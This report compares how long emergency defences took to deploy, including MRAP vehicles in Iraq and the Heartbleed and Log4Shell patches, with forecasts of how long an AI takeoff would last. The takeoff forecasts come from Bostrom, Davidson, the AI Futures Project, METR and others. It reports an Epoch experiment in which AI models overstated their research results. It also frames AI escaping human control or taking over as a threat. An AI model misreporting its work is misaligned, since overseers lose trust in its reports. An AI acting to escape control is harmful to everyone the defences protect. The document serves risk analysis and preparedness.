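# How long emergency defences took to deploy, compared with forecasts of AI takeoff

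## What exactly is being timed?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding people at nearly all mental work. Those who expect one usually point to a feedback loop in which AI that can do the work of AI researchers helps build better AI, which then does that work faster. Forecasts of its length run from months to many years. Many people who study takeoff also think it could be dangerous, because AI systems, or people using them, might gain the means to break into critical computer networks, design new pathogens or escape human control, and might do so faster than governments and companies normally react.

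One response is to harden society against such attacks. Companies can repair the software that hospitals and power grids run on. Governments can pay for vaccines and protective equipment, build factories to make more of both, or order a company to switch something off. All of this takes time, so it matters which defences people could put in place between the start and end of a dangerous takeoff. Ten years would be long enough for most things that determined governments have built in emergencies, but six months would be long enough for little unless somebody had started beforehand.

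No AI takeoff has happened yet, so the evidence has to come from other emergencies, such as wars, epidemics and cyberattacks. The deployment times reported in histories of these emergencies often measure different things. The count may start when a general asks for help or when a minister signs an order, and it may end when the first vehicle is unloaded from the ship or when the ten-thousandth is.

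### Four dates and one condition

Any emergency effort has four dates worth recording. The first credible warning is the day someone in a position to know about the threat tells someone who can act on it. The decision is the day a body with the authority and the money commits to a particular defence. First use is the day the first working unit, dose or fix enters service. Wide coverage is the day the defence has reached a stated share of the people, machines or sites at risk. Coverage rises gradually, so this date is meaningful only if the share is given.

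Recognition lag is the time between the first credible warning and the decision. Decision-to-deployment time runs from the decision to useful deployment, and what counts as useful depends on the defence. The first armoured truck protects its crew from the first day, but repairing one server in a thousand leaves 999 others for an intruder to try. Decision-to-deployment time therefore needs two figures, one for first use and one for coverage.

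Against these stands the defence window: the time between a warning that prompts action and the point at which AI could defeat the defence. A defence succeeds if

recognition lag + decision-to-deployment time < defence window,

with the lag and the window both counted from the same warning. Suppose the window is twelve months. A government that takes four months to decide and nine to deploy misses it by a month, though either step alone would have fitted comfortably. Only the sum counts, so a month saved in committee is worth as much as a month saved in a factory.

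The defence window and the takeoff are different periods. The window can open years before the takeoff if governments act on a forecast or a near miss. It can also close well before the takeoff ends, because an AI system might learn to get round a weak defence while it is still worse than people at many other things. The length of the takeoff matters most if nobody acts until the takeoff is visibly under way. The window can then last no longer than the rest of the takeoff, unless the defence would work even against the AI that exists at the end.

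### A worked case: mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq

The American effort to protect troops in Iraq from buried bombs has unusually good records for all four dates. It produced the mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicle (MRAP), an armoured truck that sits high off the ground and has a V-shaped hull to deflect a mine's blast outwards. Most troops had been using the Humvee, a light vehicle whose flat bottom takes the full blast. Mine-resistant vehicles already existed, since Rhodesia had developed them during its civil war and South Africa was working on its own by the early 1970s.

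The Department of Defense Inspector General's 2008 audit, *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process*, cites early warnings in two military reports. A November 1991 report on the Gulf War recommended mine-resistant technology in the design of all future tactical vehicles. A June 1994 report on Somalia called the Humvee a death trap if an anti-tank mine went off under it, even with a protection kit fitted. Both reports circulated throughout the Army and the Marine Corps, but over the next eight years the Pentagon bought only a limited number of mine-protected vehicles.

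*Acquisition of Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (Gansler, Lucyshyn and Varettoni, 2010) reports that bomb incidents in Iraq rose from 22 a month in June 2003 to more than 600 a month a year later. On 17 February 2005 Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, a Marine commander in western Iraq, signed an urgent request for 1,169 MRAPs. According to CBS News, he wrote that the Marines could not go on taking "serious and grave casualties" when a solution was on the market. The buying command had seen a draft of the request in November 2004 and had found nine possible suppliers by asking industry in December. It had a plan to begin fielding the vehicles in less than 18 months, by March 2006.

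In June 2005 the head of the Marine Corps decided to replace every Humvee in the theatre with the M1114, a factory-armoured Humvee already in production. By August the office that handled requests had stopped work on the request for mine-resistant vehicles. He later said he had never intended that. Hejlik told the auditors that the M1114 had met the threat at the time and that he had expected the mine-resistant vehicles within two to five years. The Department of Defense Inspector General did not accept this reading, because the request had asked for them urgently, as priority 1.

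There was a case for the M1114 because it was already in production and could be supplied quickly. But insurgents found a way round its better armour less than a year after the Marines began fielding it in September 2005. In the summer of 2006 they responded by planting more bombs underneath vehicles, where the M1114's flat bottom was still as weak as before.

Field commanders asked again, for 185 mine-resistant vehicles in May 2006 and another 1,000 in July, this time through a channel that served all the armed forces. US Central Command, which ran the war, approved both requests on 26 October, and the first contracts followed in November. The programme's first vehicles entered service in Iraq in April 2007. Bomb-disposal and route-clearance teams had used a few similar trucks since 2003, but this was the first time such vehicles carried ordinary troops in large numbers. On 2 May 2007 the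 defence secretary, Robert Gates, directed the Pentagon to treat the vehicles as its highest-priority purchase, in a memo cited by the Congressional Research Service (2008). Pentagon officials Young, Greenwalt and Hoover (2007), however, testified to Congress six months later that the order came on 30 May.

Production started from almost nothing. Industry could build fewer than ten of the vehicles a month in December 2006, by the account of Young and colleagues. A year later it delivered 1,189 in a month, according to 

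*Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008), a review by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes how the Pentagon bought these vehicles quickly. The Pentagon gave contracts to nine makers at once, ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began, and paid to expand the supply of armour steel and tyres. It accepted some waste in return for speed: more than 100 vehicles from two of the makers were never sent to war.

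There were 563 MRAPs in the theatre in early November 2007. The number reached 1,500 by the end of that year and passed 5,000 by 5 April 2008, according to U.S. Transportation Command's *Supply chain partners deliver 5,000+ MRAPs to warfighters*. The Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP)* (2009) reports that units had 10,266 in Iraq and 1,865 in Afghanistan by 24 March 2009.

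### One programme, several speeds

The table gives the time from five possible starting dates to first use and to two levels of deployment.

| Clock starts at | First use (April 2007) | 5,000 in theatre (April 2008) | About 12,100 fielded (March 2009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somalia report, June 1994 | nearly 13 years | nearly 14 years | nearly 15 years |
| Marines' request, February 2005 | 26 months | 38 months | 49 months |
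| Renewed request, May 2006 | 11 months | 22 months | 34 months |
| First contracts, November 2006 | 5 months | 17 months | 28 months |
| Gates's order, May 2007 | already in service | 11 months | 23 months |

People who praised the programme and people who condemned it were mostly timing different intervals. Gates called it the first major defence procurement since the Second World War to go from concept to full-scale production in under a year. Senators Biden and Bond wrote to him that delays since February 2005 had led to between 621 and 742 deaths, an estimate that depends on guesses about how soon the vehicles could have arrived and whom they would have saved. Official accounts also use different start dates. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009) dates the programme's start to February 2007, while the U.S. Army's *10,000th MRAP fielded in Iraq* counts from April of that year. Gansler and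 colleagues put the time the military took to approve the purchase at 20 months or at five, depending on which request they count from.

About 21 of the 26 months between Hejlik's request and first use passed before anyone signed a contract. That delay was recognition lag, and little of it was due to engineering. In May 2006 the Pentagon ordered a similar vehicle for the Iraqi army, and deliveries began within 90 days. The order was small and drew on an active production line, so it is weak evidence of how fast thousands could have been delivered, but it suggests that American troops could have received a first batch much sooner.

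Coverage needs to be measured with the same care, because the number of vehicles required kept rising. The approved requirement was 1,185 in late 2006, 7,774 by May 2007 and more than 15,000 by that September. The 1,500 vehicles in the theatre at the end of 2007 were more than Hejlik had asked for, but only about a tenth of what the military wanted by then. Factory output also overstates coverage. Makers had delivered 9,121 vehicles by May 2008, but GAO estimated that only about 6,600 had been fielded. After delivery, a Navy centre in South Carolina still had to install radios, bomb jammers and other equipment in each vehicle, which then had to be flown or shipped to the war.

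If the warning and the decision had both come in November 2006, the vehicles' first use would have fallen well within a hypothetical one-year defence window, but the five-thousandth vehicle would have come five months after it closed. If the window had opened with the request of February 2005, it would have closed before the military bought anything under the programme.

### The default clock

Unless a passage gives another starting date, this report measures time from the decision to deploy a defence. Contracts, orders and budgets record when a decision was made, whereas the date of the first credible warning is open to hindsight, because someone looking back after a disaster can find an earlier warning. Starting at the decision also isolates the work of making and distributing a defence, which is easier to compare across emergencies than the politics that came before. For the mine-resistant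 vehicles, the decision date is November 2006, when approval and contracts coincided. Most of the vehicles came after Gates's order, so readers who consider that order the real commitment can subtract six months from the coverage figures.

This clock leaves out delay before the decision to act, so it makes slow deciders look faster than they were. By this measure the vehicles took five months to reach first use, but that excludes the wait for Marines who needed them in 2005. This report therefore gives recognition lag as a separate figure wherever the record has a date for the warning, and always gives first use and coverage separately. Figures from sources that start the clock at a different point keep that starting point. Among audits of urgent military requests, for example, GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) counts from the Joint Staff's validation of a request, while GAO's *Warfighter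 Support* (2010) counts from the earlier endorsement by commanders in the theatre.

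## How long is an AI takeoff expected to last?

Forecasts of takeoff differ in their start and end points as much as deployment records do. Someone who expects a takeoff of "about a year" may be counting from when AI takes over the programming at a leading AI company, or from when it takes over all the research there. The count may end when AI matches the best human experts or when it far surpasses them. Many forecasts give only a date, such as superintelligence by 2030, which is consistent with a takeoff of either ten weeks or three years.

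### The early positions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the best-known classification of takeoff speeds in *Superintelligence* (2014), based on the time between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He argued that people would have no time to respond during a fast takeoff, so the outcome would depend on the preparations they had already made.

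In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave reasons to expect a fast takeoff. He argued that an AI that gets better at designing AI can use that improvement to design still better AI. He took human evolution as evidence that the returns on this work need not fall quickly, since human brains are only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but give people enormously greater abilities.

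Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued for a slow takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined this as one in which the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it first completes one within a single year. The economy ordinarily takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. It might last only a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate. They disagreed mostly about how much warning there would be, because Christiano expected AI somewhat weaker than superintelligence to have visibly transformed the economy first.

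Tom Davidson estimated how long takeoff would last in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He modelled how much more computing power AI would need to go from doing 20% of the tasks that make up mental work to doing all of them. He gave that step about a 10% chance of taking under three months, 25% of taking under a year, 50% of taking under three years and 80% of taking under ten. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. With these faster inputs, his model reaches full automation in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of 2040.

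### Why each doubling might take less time than the last

Most forecasts of a takeoff lasting a year or less depend on a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms keep the feedback loop running quickly without more chips. Davidson and Tom Houlden analysed this scenario in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

Suppose AI does all the research at one company, using a fixed number of chips. If that research doubles the efficiency of the company's software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which find the next improvements sooner. But the easy improvements run out, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is larger.

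Davidson and Houlden's condition is that each doubling of research effort, counted as the total done to date, must more than double software efficiency. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles once. One more doubling of efficiency then requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before it. The workforce doing that work is twice as large. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

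*q* = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2.

If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If *r* is 2, *q* is about 0.7 and the doublings get steadily shorter. If *r* is 0.8, *q* is about 1.2 and progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

When the first doubling takes a time *T*, the time for *n* doublings is *T* + *Tq* + *Tq*² and so on, which adds up to

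*T*(1 − *q*^*n*)/(1 − *q*).

If the first doubling takes four months, a figure chosen only for illustration, and *q* is 0.7, five doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.168)/0.3, or about 11 months, compared with 20 at a steady pace. The next table shows the totals for other values of *q*.

| Each doubling takes | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times as long as the last | 11 months | 13 months |
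| 0.9 times as long | 16 months | 26 months |
| as long as the last | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 times as long | 30 months | nearly 9 years |

The second five doublings add less than two months if *q* is 0.7, but more than six years if it is 1.2. A forecaster who is unsure whether *q* is a little above or below 1 is therefore unsure whether the takeoff would last one year or ten, even with firm views on everything else. Davidson and Houlden had this uncertainty. Their central estimate of *r* was 1.2, which implies mild acceleration, but their range ran from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought a software intelligence explosion was about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten. Estimating the time to superintelligence from these figures also requires guessing how many years of ordinary progress away it is.

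The formula also leaves out some factors that would slow a takeoff. However many AI researchers there are, they need chips to test their ideas. A company has to train a new model before it can benefit from most improvements, and software efficiency must have some limit. On the other hand, companies keep buying chips, which speeds up progress even in a loop with *q* above 1.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

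The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published the most detailed estimates of the interval. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in the course of one year. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* broke the climb into a series of milestones and estimated the time between each pair, partly by intuition. The group's later AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues released in December 2025, has four milestones that matter most here:

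- Automated Coder (AC): AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): AI that makes all the human AI researchers at such a company unnecessary.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.
- Superintelligence (ASI): AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental tasks. The model requires a lead over the best people twice as large as the best people's lead over the median professional.

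For the stage before AC, the model extrapolates the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. It then adjusts for slower growth in chips and staff, and for the help AI already gives to AI research.

To get from AC to SAR, AI needs what the group calls research taste, which is the skill of choosing a direction, picking the experiments worth running and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, but chips limit how many it can run, so progress comes to depend on choosing better ones. This stage goes quickly if AI already has good taste when it reaches AC, or if its taste improves quickly with further training.

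After SAR the loop is closed, and the model's simulations vary widely. Some go from SAR to ASI in months, while in others the acceleration dies out and the company has to wait for more chips. The fastest runs usually need AI's research taste to improve so quickly that each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even with no new chips. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The newer model's median ratio is 1.2 if better taste is the only thing driving progress, but 38% of its simulations have a ratio below 1 and 17% have one below 0.7. The ratio is similar to Davidson and Houlden's *q*, but the numbers are not exactly comparable because these doublings are of AI's effect on research speed.

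With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in under one year and a 43% chance of under three. He raised these to 30% and 60% to allow for things the model omits. Once AI can do most mental work, it could speed up chip design and manufacture, and companies with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. He raised the three-year figure by more because automating chip-making and the wider economy might bring superintelligence within three years even if better research taste alone did not set off an intelligence explosion.

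Kokotajlo also leaned towards faster takeoffs than the model gave, and he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on the date of AC. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, by February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the interval from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year and Lifland's was about two. In August the group made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the earlier version had not accounted for the training a company must do before it can use an improvement.

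Lifland's odds are an average over every date at which AC might arrive. In the model, an early AC tends to come with a fast takeoff, because AI abilities that improve quickly before AC usually improve quickly afterwards too. If AC arrives soon, the model therefore puts the chance of a takeoff of under a year at more than 30%. Kokotajlo doubted the link because a late AC would arrive in a world with far more chips, which might make the takeoff extremely fast.

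### The November 2026 update

In December 2025 Kokotajlo did not expect much evidence about takeoff speed to appear over the next year. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published some on 5 November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR tried to measure how much faster Anthropic, a leading AI company, was improving its models than before, and how much of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

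According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff work on the estimate for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

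The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure, and the benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80% because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

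Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures to update their own forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, within fourteen months of the update, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

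Those two forecasts imply a short interval between the milestones. In the group's model, TED-AI normally follows SAR, so an author who gives even odds to TED-AI before 2028 must think that in most futures where SAR arrives in 2027, TED-AI follows by the end of that year. When the authors kept only the simulations that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date for SAR was February 2027. *AI Takeoff*, a rival analysis (ronbodkin, 2026), puts the group's median for TED-AI at July 2027. Together, these dates suggest a gap of roughly five months, but the gap between two medians can differ from the median gap, and the two dates may come from different runs of the model. The simulations also gave later dates for SAR when the authors required them to match a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

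The update also cites a toy model by Davidson that reaches superintelligence in around a year. The model assumes that a software-only singularity (another name for a software intelligence explosion) happens, so the figure doesn't indicate whether the loop would work.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a doubling of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. AI improves through more training compute and better software. If only software progress has sped up, it must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three, to double the total. Software research needs both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, effective labour must have grown by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get used up sooner at the faster pace, so Cotra guesses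 that effective labour has grown about ten times. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. If this compounds as AI improves, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

If a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace of progress, then chips are already holding research back a good deal, and every further speed-up will need a much larger increase in AI labour. This is a reason for caution about the one-year forecast, which assumes that AI can keep supplying such increases.

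Christiano argued for slow takeoff in 2018, but in November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also put the risk of AI taking over within that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that would slow them significantly. AI had not yet replaced the coding staff of a leading company, so if superintelligence came that soon, the takeoff from AC onwards would take less than a year.

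Others changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought people were reacting too strongly to a single report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months.

### Evidence for a slower takeoff

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and in October 2026 reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But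 at the end of November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The October report deserves more weight than the remark because it rests on a measured trend, while the remark came with no figure. But the remark is later, and a change that began in the autumn would barely show in a trend measured up to October. A steady pace at Google DeepMind also doesn't contradict a doubled pace at Anthropic, since companies may differ in how well they use AI, and a fast takeoff could start at one of them.

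Measured AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than a feedback loop. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like this can speed up progress for a while without making the next technique easier to find. METR accepted that something similar had probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, which is why its 80% figure refers only to the acceleration still under way a year later.

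*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which Epoch AI published in October 2026, provides more direct evidence. Researchers asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are a poor measure of their ability to invent one.

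OpenAI's figures are also uneven. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the company's agents finished 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Usage has grown faster than either success rate. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that daily spending on coding agents among OpenAI's heaviest-using researchers rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because so much AI research consists of well-defined problems with checkable answers, the kind on which AI has advanced furthest in mathematics.

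The slower AI learns the remaining, harder-to-check part of research, the longer that part might delay a takeoff. An analysis by ronbodkin tries to estimate the delay with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model. It splits research taste into two skills. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full scale, which a company can check by running the larger experiment. The second is judging whether a better test score means a better model for real purposes, which is slow and hard to check. In this model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes. If the hard-to-check skill improves at a sixth of that rate, TED-AI arrives twenty months later, in February 2029. Nobody has good data on how fast that skill will improve.

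Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI working with a fixed pool of chips and data could keep improving through many successive factors of ten before the gains ran out, though he does not dispute that AI helps researchers. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he did not say how long the takeoff would last. Someone who thinks progress has to wait for new chips and real-world data would expect a longer takeoff than someone who does not.

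The longest estimates measure how long AI will take to change the economy, rather than how quickly the models will improve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this change will take decades. They distinguish inventing new methods from developing useful products, and both from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Electric motors took about forty years to raise productivity much, because factories first had to change their layout and train their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the same delays would apply to AI however fast a laboratory improved its models, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

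The argument that slow adoption will delay AI's effects is stronger for economic growth than for defence. Hospitals may take twenty years to adopt an AI system that took one year to build, but an attacker could use that system to break into a hospital's network before the hospital adopts it. Slow adoption may even hurt defenders, because they have to change how thousands of organisations work, while an attacker needs only one working system. The argument is more useful for attacks that would need factories, robots or the cooperation of many people. In those cases, even if takeoff inside a laboratory were fast, it could be much longer before AI could cause the most harm.

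### Four takeoff lengths to plan against

These views support four lengths of takeoff. They do not all start the clock at the same milestone.

| Length | Interval measured | Who gives it weight |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 20% to 100% of mental tasks; SAR to ASI | Davidson gave it about one chance in ten in 2023; only the fastest simulations in the AI Futures Model are this short |
| One year | AC to ASI | Kokotajlo's median in February 2026; Lifland gave 30% to anything shorter in December 2025; Davidson's toy model, if the software loop works |
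| Three years | AC to ASI; 20% to 100% of mental tasks | Lifland gave 60% to anything shorter in December 2025, with a median of about two years by February; Davidson's median in 2023 |
| A decade or more | 20% to 100% of mental tasks; change in the wider economy | Davidson gave about one chance in five; Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades for economic change; Erdil's doubts about the software loop point this way |

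The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts are a reason to put more weight on a one-year takeoff and less on a three-year one. They add little support for a three-month takeoff, because the group's medians for SAR and TED-AI are already about five months apart, and ASI comes later still. How much weight to shift depends largely on how much one trusts METR's 80% figure. The group's record is a reason not to accept the whole shift. In December 2025 an improved model led it to forecast full coding automation three to five years later than in *AI 2027*. By August 2026 its forecasters had moved their dates earlier again, and in November they moved them much earlier still. The biggest reason for the November change was METR's study of a single company.

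## How long does it take to repair software everywhere it runs?

An intruder trying to break into a power company's network, whether a person or an AI system, will often look for a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets outsiders do something the owner never meant to allow. The standard defence is a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. One company or a few volunteers can write and release a patch, often within days. Installing it on every machine that runs the software depends on thousands or millions of separate owners, some of whom do not know they run it, and can take years.

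### Heartbleed, 2014

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts connections for a large share of the world's websites. In 2012 it gained a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the real one. An attacker could send a nearly empty message, give its length as 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to it in the other computer's memory. That might include passwords or the private key with which a website proves its identity. To fix the flaw, known as Heartbleed, OpenSSL's developers only had to add the missing comparison.

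*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, reconstructs how the flaw was found and fixed. Neel Mehta, a security employee at Google, found it on 21 March 2014, and Google patched its own servers the same day. Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. The team released a repaired version for anyone to download on 7 April, 17 days after Mehta's discovery. By then, a security firm had found the flaw independently.

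From 9 April, the researchers measured coverage by repeatedly testing the million most popular websites and random samples of 1% of all public internet addresses. Their scanner sent each server a heartbeat message with no content. A patched server ignored it, while an unpatched one replied with meaningless padding, so the test could find the flaw without reading anybody's data. The scanner sometimes timed out and recorded a vulnerable server as safe. The researchers estimated this error at 6.5–10.5%, so slightly more servers were vulnerable than their figures show.

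Nobody had scanned for the flaw before the announcement, but an estimated 24% to 55% of the popular sites that offered encrypted connections were probably vulnerable at the start. Two days after the release, 11.5% were still vulnerable, and by 4 June, 58 days after the release, 3.1% were. On those figures, owners patched between about half and four-fifths of the vulnerable sites in two days, and roughly nine-tenths in two months.

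The busiest sites fixed the flaw first. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, but only five still were after a day, and none of the top 500 were after two. Progress nearly stopped after about two weeks, and the share of vulnerable sites fell only slightly between late April and early June. The flaw also affected printers, security cameras, firewalls and dozens of other products whose owners may never have heard of OpenSSL.

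How much of the internet was patched depended heavily on a few companies. Ten networks, most of them belonging to hosting or cloud companies, contained more than half of the vulnerable servers. Between 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share of all encrypted servers fell from 4.6% to 2.6%, mainly because a few of those hosts patched their machines. Progress elsewhere was more gradual. Kudelski Security's *Heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) reports separate scans of every public address, which found 1.76 million vulnerable servers on 10 April and 1.47 million three days later, a fall of 17%.

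Patching also could not secure a private key that an attacker had already copied. To be safe, the owner of an exposed site had to create a new key, obtain a new certificate for it and cancel the old certificate. Among the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, 73% had installed the patch a month later, but only 10% had replaced their certificates. Of those that did, 14% reused the old key, so the new certificate did not protect them. The owners of all these sites had failed to patch in the first two days, so they were probably less careful than average. Even so, counting only patches would have made their sites look much safer than they were.

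Some of the delay arose because operators didn't know their servers were vulnerable, a problem that is easy to fix. Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues began contacting the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers, about 150,000 machines in all. They split the operators into two waves so that the second group could serve as a comparison for the first. Operators in the first group were 47% more likely to patch than those who had not yet been contacted.

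### Log4Shell, 2021

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. If a certain kind of text got into that record, Log4j would fetch code from an address in the text and run it. An attacker could take over a server by, for example, typing such text into a login box. This flaw became known as Log4Shell.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an investigation by a US government panel on major cyber incidents, documents a 16-day gap between the first report of the flaw and the release of a fix. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021. Log4j's volunteer developers added a fix to their code on 5 December and released it on 10 December, earlier than planned, because people had begun to discuss the flaw in public. Researchers then found more flaws, which required three further versions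 by the end of the month, so owners who had patched promptly had to patch again.

The Log4j fix was harder to install than the Heartbleed fix because Log4j is built into thousands of other products. A hospital whose scheduling program contained Log4j often had to wait for the program's maker to issue an update. Before that, someone had to discover that the program contained Log4j, which ordinary scanning tools often missed. Log4j's developers had no list of users because anyone could download it and build it into other software.

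On 17 December 2021, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued *ED 22-02*, a binding order to civilian federal agencies. It gave them until 5 pm on 23 December, six days later, to list all their most exposed systems, those that accepted data from the internet, and to patch, temporarily protect or disconnect each affected product on them. There was no such deadline for complete repair, partly because many vendors had not yet produced a patch. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about as much as sixteen people work in a year.

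Seven months after the release, the Cyber Safety Review Board found that many organisations had not finished patching. It called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for many years, "perhaps a decade or longer".

Later figures are consistent with that forecast, though none tests it directly. Shortly after the disclosure, 43% of Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions, according to ITPro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. By 2025 the share had fallen to about 13% of nearly 300 million downloads, according to Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk*. Sonatype sells tools for managing software components like Log4j. It also counts downloads, which are a poor proxy for machines because one company's automated system may fetch the same old version thousands of times.

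Security companies that look at applications instead report conflicting figures. Two years after the disclosure, Veracode found the original flaw in 2.8% of the applications it identified as using Log4j, according to ITPro's *Log4j*. In late 2024, Contrast Security found vulnerable versions in 12% of Java applications, according to ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?*. Exposure is unlikely to have quadrupled in a year. The companies examine different applications and may differ in which versions they call vulnerable.

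The exposure did less damage than many experts had predicted. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks a second. Yet by July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, though it added that nobody collects complete data on such attacks. Temporary measures may have limited the damage. Engineers who could not patch deleted the faulty part of Log4j, blocked suspicious traffic or took machines off the network, all of which can be much quicker than a full repair.

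### A fix in 78 minutes, and then ten days of work

Patching might be slow just because owners feel little urgency, since an unpatched server usually keeps working. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 helps test this, because the affected machines had stopped working and their owners badly wanted them fixed.

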